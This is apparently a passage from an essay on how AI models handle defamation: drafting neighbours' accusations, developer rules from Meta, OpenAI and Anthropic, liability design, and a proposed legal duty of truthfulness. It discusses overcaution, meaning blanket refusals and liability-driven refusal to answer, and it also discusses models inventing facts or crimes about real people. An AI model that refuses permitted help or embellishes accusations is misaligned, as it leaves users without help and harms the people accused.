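Some developers have a specific prohibition that seems to cover this case. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models forbids using them to create defamatory statements. The policy addresses users, but a developer could give a model the same rule. Whether the rule applied would depend on whether Marrable took the bicycle, because in most legal systems a true accusation is not defamatory. The model can't check this, so in practice it would either refuse to write any accusation or accept every user's account as true.

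A model that refused to help with any accusation would be predictable and easy to test, but it would also refuse a cleaner who wants to tell other cleaners that a named employer has not paid her. People like her often have no lawyer or journalist, so they may need the model's help more than anyone.

A general duty of honesty and care lets the model treat the two women differently, but the model may also write a draft one day and refuse the same request the next. An outsider can't easily tell which response was the mistake. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that people need "a clear public framework" for how AI systems should behave. Detailed rules come closer to providing one, at least for the cases their writers thought of.

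OpenAI's October 2025 rules require models to refuse a request for a letter that plays on the insecurities of "my neighbor John" to turn him against the mayor, but they include no similar example of a post accusing John of theft. Explicit instructions override the rule against abuse, and OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions and not to question users about their motives before deciding whether to help. A model that followed these rules closely would probably write the post about Marrable, though it should not add any facts.

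Anthropic's approach gives more weight to the fact that Marrable is absent and cannot object. The post would be the user's statement, so Claude's honesty standard doesn't settle the matter, but Claude still has a duty not to harm third parties on a user's behalf. Claude would have to consider how strong the user's evidence is, who will read the post, and whether another version would help her just as much.

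Either set of rules allows a better answer than simply writing the post or refusing. The model can ask what she saw, which is a question about evidence and not about her motives. If she has only a hunch, it can leave out the name:

"My blue bicycle disappeared from outside number 14 on Tuesday evening. If you saw anything or have camera footage, please message me."

The model should explain why it left Marrable out and offer to help her report the theft to the police. This version may also be more likely to get the bicycle back, because it is a request for information rather than the start of an argument.

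If her doorbell camera recorded Marrable wheeling the bicycle away, the model can help her write that he did. "Colin Marrable is a thief" claims more than the recording shows, because he might have mistaken the bicycle for his own. The model should still suggest asking him or going to the police before she tells the whole street. But if she decides to describe the recording publicly, a refusal would be hard to justify.

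### What the model asserts and what it drafts

A reader who asks a chatbot whether Marrable is a thief relies on the chatbot, while a neighbour who reads the post relies on the woman who signed it. She supplied the facts, may have seen what happened, and can answer questions about it. A model can therefore help her make a claim that it could not responsibly make itself. Anthropic similarly holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without instructions than for things somebody asked it to do.

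OpenAI's closest rule concerns sensitive material that users paste into the chat, such as a school directory full of phone numbers. The model may translate, reformat or summarise it, but should not add disallowed content. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds little risk. That is convincing for the directory but less so for an accusation, because the harm to Marrable comes from other people believing it. If the model makes a clumsy, furious post calm and well organised, the new version could persuade neighbours who might have dismissed the original.

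The restriction on adding material is more useful, because models tend to embellish when they write. A model told "Colin stole my bike" could easily write "After a string of thefts that has left residents afraid, I have to speak out about Colin Marrable." The model invented the other thefts and the frightened residents, but they appear in the user's post, and she may not notice them. A model that drafts an accusation should use only the facts the user supplied, and it is fairly easy to check a draft against her messages.

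A drafted accusation can also be reused later as information about the person it accuses. If the woman's husband asks the same chatbot whether Marrable is honest, and the system remembers earlier conversations, it should say that the only information it has is an accusation from her, rather than state as fact that he stole a bicycle. If she publishes the post, a search tool may later return it as a web page about Marrable, and a second model could then cite as evidence an accusation that the first one wrote.

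Some chatbots can now publish posts as well as help write them, so the neighbours may see a post that nobody has reread. The model should show the user the final version and get her approval before posting any accusation against a named person.

### Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley on design

Developers can change rules like these whenever they want. Some scholars would rather have the law create pressure for careful models. Henderson and colleagues argue that the legal analysis depends on how a system works. They consider several designs:

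- a model trained on internet text, with little else added;
- a system that only quotes existing pages;
- one that retrieves pages and writes its own answer from them;
- one that developers adjust using people's ratings of its answers;
- one that checks or filters text as the model produces it;
- one that declines when it does not know.

They ask how such choices affect immunity under Section 230, and liability if that immunity fails. They warn courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage.

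If a local news site falsely reports that Orrelby took bribes, a system that only quotes will repeat the accusation word for word, and its developer has a good claim to immunity. A better system might add that the site is the only source and that the council cleared her. But the system wrote those additions itself, so its developer is more exposed to liability if they are wrong. A court that looked only at who wrote the words would therefore favour the developer whose system is worse for Orrelby.

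The risk of being sued can also discourage developers from testing their models. In red teaming, researchers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful text. If their records show that the model often invents crimes, a plaintiff may use them as evidence that the company knew of the problem. A company that never tested its model would have no such records to hand over. Courts could reduce this incentive by counting tests and repairs in the developer's favour and treating a failure to test as careless.

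One free speech objection is that judges would end up supervising how companies design systems that produce speech. A court that can call it negligent to release a model that answers without searching has a lot of influence over what millions of people can read. A standard that depends on technical details is also hard to predict, and developers who can't predict it will block more than they need to.

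The objection is strongest when a court would have to decide how a model should discuss an election or a religion, and weaker when the question is whether the developer checked that a cited page mentions the person accused. That check favours no viewpoint, and developers could know about it in advance. Predictability is still a problem, because techniques change faster than courts decide cases. A method that was unreliable in 2023 may be standard today, so an old judgment could easily make a developer too cautious or not cautious enough.

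### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell describe a wider harm they call "careless speech". They use the term for plausible, confident answers that contain errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be small, but they fear that together the errors will degrade what a society knows. They found that EU law imposes duties of truthfulness only in limited areas, and they propose a broader duty for companies that provide language models. They base it partly on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case over Google's autocomplete.

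This duty would cover much that defamation law misses, such as Orrelby's invented medal, and nobody would have to wait for a victim to find the error and sue. But because it is designed to protect public knowledge, it would not necessarily give a remedy to someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer.

One objection to a general duty of truthfulness is that somebody has to decide what is true. A government with that power could label an accurate report about its own corruption as careless speech, and companies would have good reason to agree. American courts would be especially wary. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and most of the justices refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. The case involved a criminal penalty for a man who lied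 about himself, so it would not decide a dispute over a company's product, but a general duty of truthfulness would still be hard to defend in court.

Wachter and her co-authors want companies to align their models with the truth through open and democratic processes, which should make official control harder to hide. A narrower duty would do more to prevent official control. A law could require companies to have reasonable methods for finding sources, checking quotations and correcting errors about identifiable people, and leave courts to judge those methods. Regulators would not then need an official answer to every disputed question. The narrower duty would give up much of what Wachter and her co-authors want, since many careless errors do not concern any particular person.

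Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers no new statute. He argues that lawmakers tend to overreact to new technology, as they did to the printing press and video games, and that large companies often shape the resulting rules to suit themselves. Legislators also have to guess how a technology will develop. In his view, the general law of torts, contracts and crime can already handle most of the problems, and judges can adapt it case by case.

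His warning about large companies is a good reason to be careful with a truth duty, because OpenAI and Google could afford to comply with detailed requirements that would ruin a small developer. But judges can adapt the law only if cases reach them, and the disputes involving Jeffery Battle, Brian Hood and Ashley MacIsaac produced no public ruling on the false statements themselves. If the matter is left to the courts, developers may wait a long time for guidance they could use now.

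### Objections to taking norms from the law

All of this assumes that the law is a good guide to how a model should behave. There are serious reasons to doubt this, including that the law differs between countries and between US states. Spahn won damages in New York over an invented medal, while Texas does not recognise false light at all. Thailand punishes insults to its king with up to 15 years in prison. A developer that applied the strictest rule everywhere would limit what Canadians can read about a monarch to what Thai law allows. If it followed each country's law separately, its model would describe the same person differently in different countries.

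Thailand's law against insulting the king shows that a legal rule is not necessarily good guidance. A developer should borrow a legal rule only if the reason for it would also convince someone outside that legal system. The rule against putting words in people's mouths easily meets this test. German and American judges both accepted it, though they disagreed about how much an altered quotation must change the meaning. The Thai law has no such support. A company may still have to obey it in Thailand, but it need not train its model to treat the law as good manners everywhere else.

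Liability also gives companies a reason to stop their models from answering. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about whether a builder has cheated customers, and 990 of the answers are right. Each correct answer saves a user an average of $1,000, for a total of $990,000. The other ten answers falsely accuse honest builders and cost them $20,000 each, for a total of $200,000. If the company has to pay for that harm and earns only a few cents per answer, it loses about $200 per question and will stop answering. That is rational for the company, but users lose $990,000 in savings while builders avoid only $200,000 in harm.

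The honest builders would be right to object to being falsely accused for the sake of answers that are useful overall. The model can protect them without refusing to answer. If it names a builder as a cheat only when it has found a court judgment or a regulator's decision about that builder, most of the ten errors should disappear while many of the useful answers remain. A lawyer thinking only about damages may not bother with this check, because refusing is cheaper. Developers should therefore use the law's methods of checking claims without adopting its incentive to refuse.

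The objection about powerful people is the most troubling. A minister who dislikes an accurate report can send complaint after complaint. Volokh's notice proposal would help her if companies removed claims without checking them. A vague duty of care would also help her, since she can always describe criticism as harmful.

Treating public and private people differently is part of the answer. If several newspapers report that a mayor steered contracts to her brother, a model should mention the reports when a user asks about her record in office, because voters need to judge her. It should include her denial, but it should keep mentioning the reports even if she complains. If one web page describes a dispute between a private person and his brother over their mother's house, the model should normally leave it out of an answer about who he is, since hardly anyone needs to judge him.

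However, developers should adopt only part of American law's distinction between public and private figures. US courts make public figures prove actual malice so that people who criticise the powerful need not fear being sued over an honest mistake. This is a good reason to limit damages, but it does not justify a lower standard of accuracy for the model. A fabricated criminal accusation against a senator is just as false as one against a private citizen, and it may mislead many more people. A person's public role should affect which true information is relevant and how freely the model reports criticism.

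Many people are public in only one respect. A head teacher's handling of the school budget is a public matter, but her divorce usually is not. An accusation should not itself make someone public, as Mark Walters argued in Georgia.

Sourced reporting also needs firm protection. A model should be able to repeat a serious allegation about a public person if a reliable outlet has investigated it, as long as the model names the outlet and doesn't present the allegation as proven. This protection can't depend on how many pages support a claim, because a rich person can pay for flattering articles and many websites can copy one false accusation. The model has to look for reports that rest on separate evidence.

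Models will still leave out some accurate reporting. An investigative journalist may be the only person to publish a true story, based on witnesses she cannot name. A model that waited for a second source would help the subject keep the story quiet. If the subject is a public figure, the model should report the story and say that it comes from one outlet with unnamed sources. The same evidence should usually not be enough for a claim about a private person.
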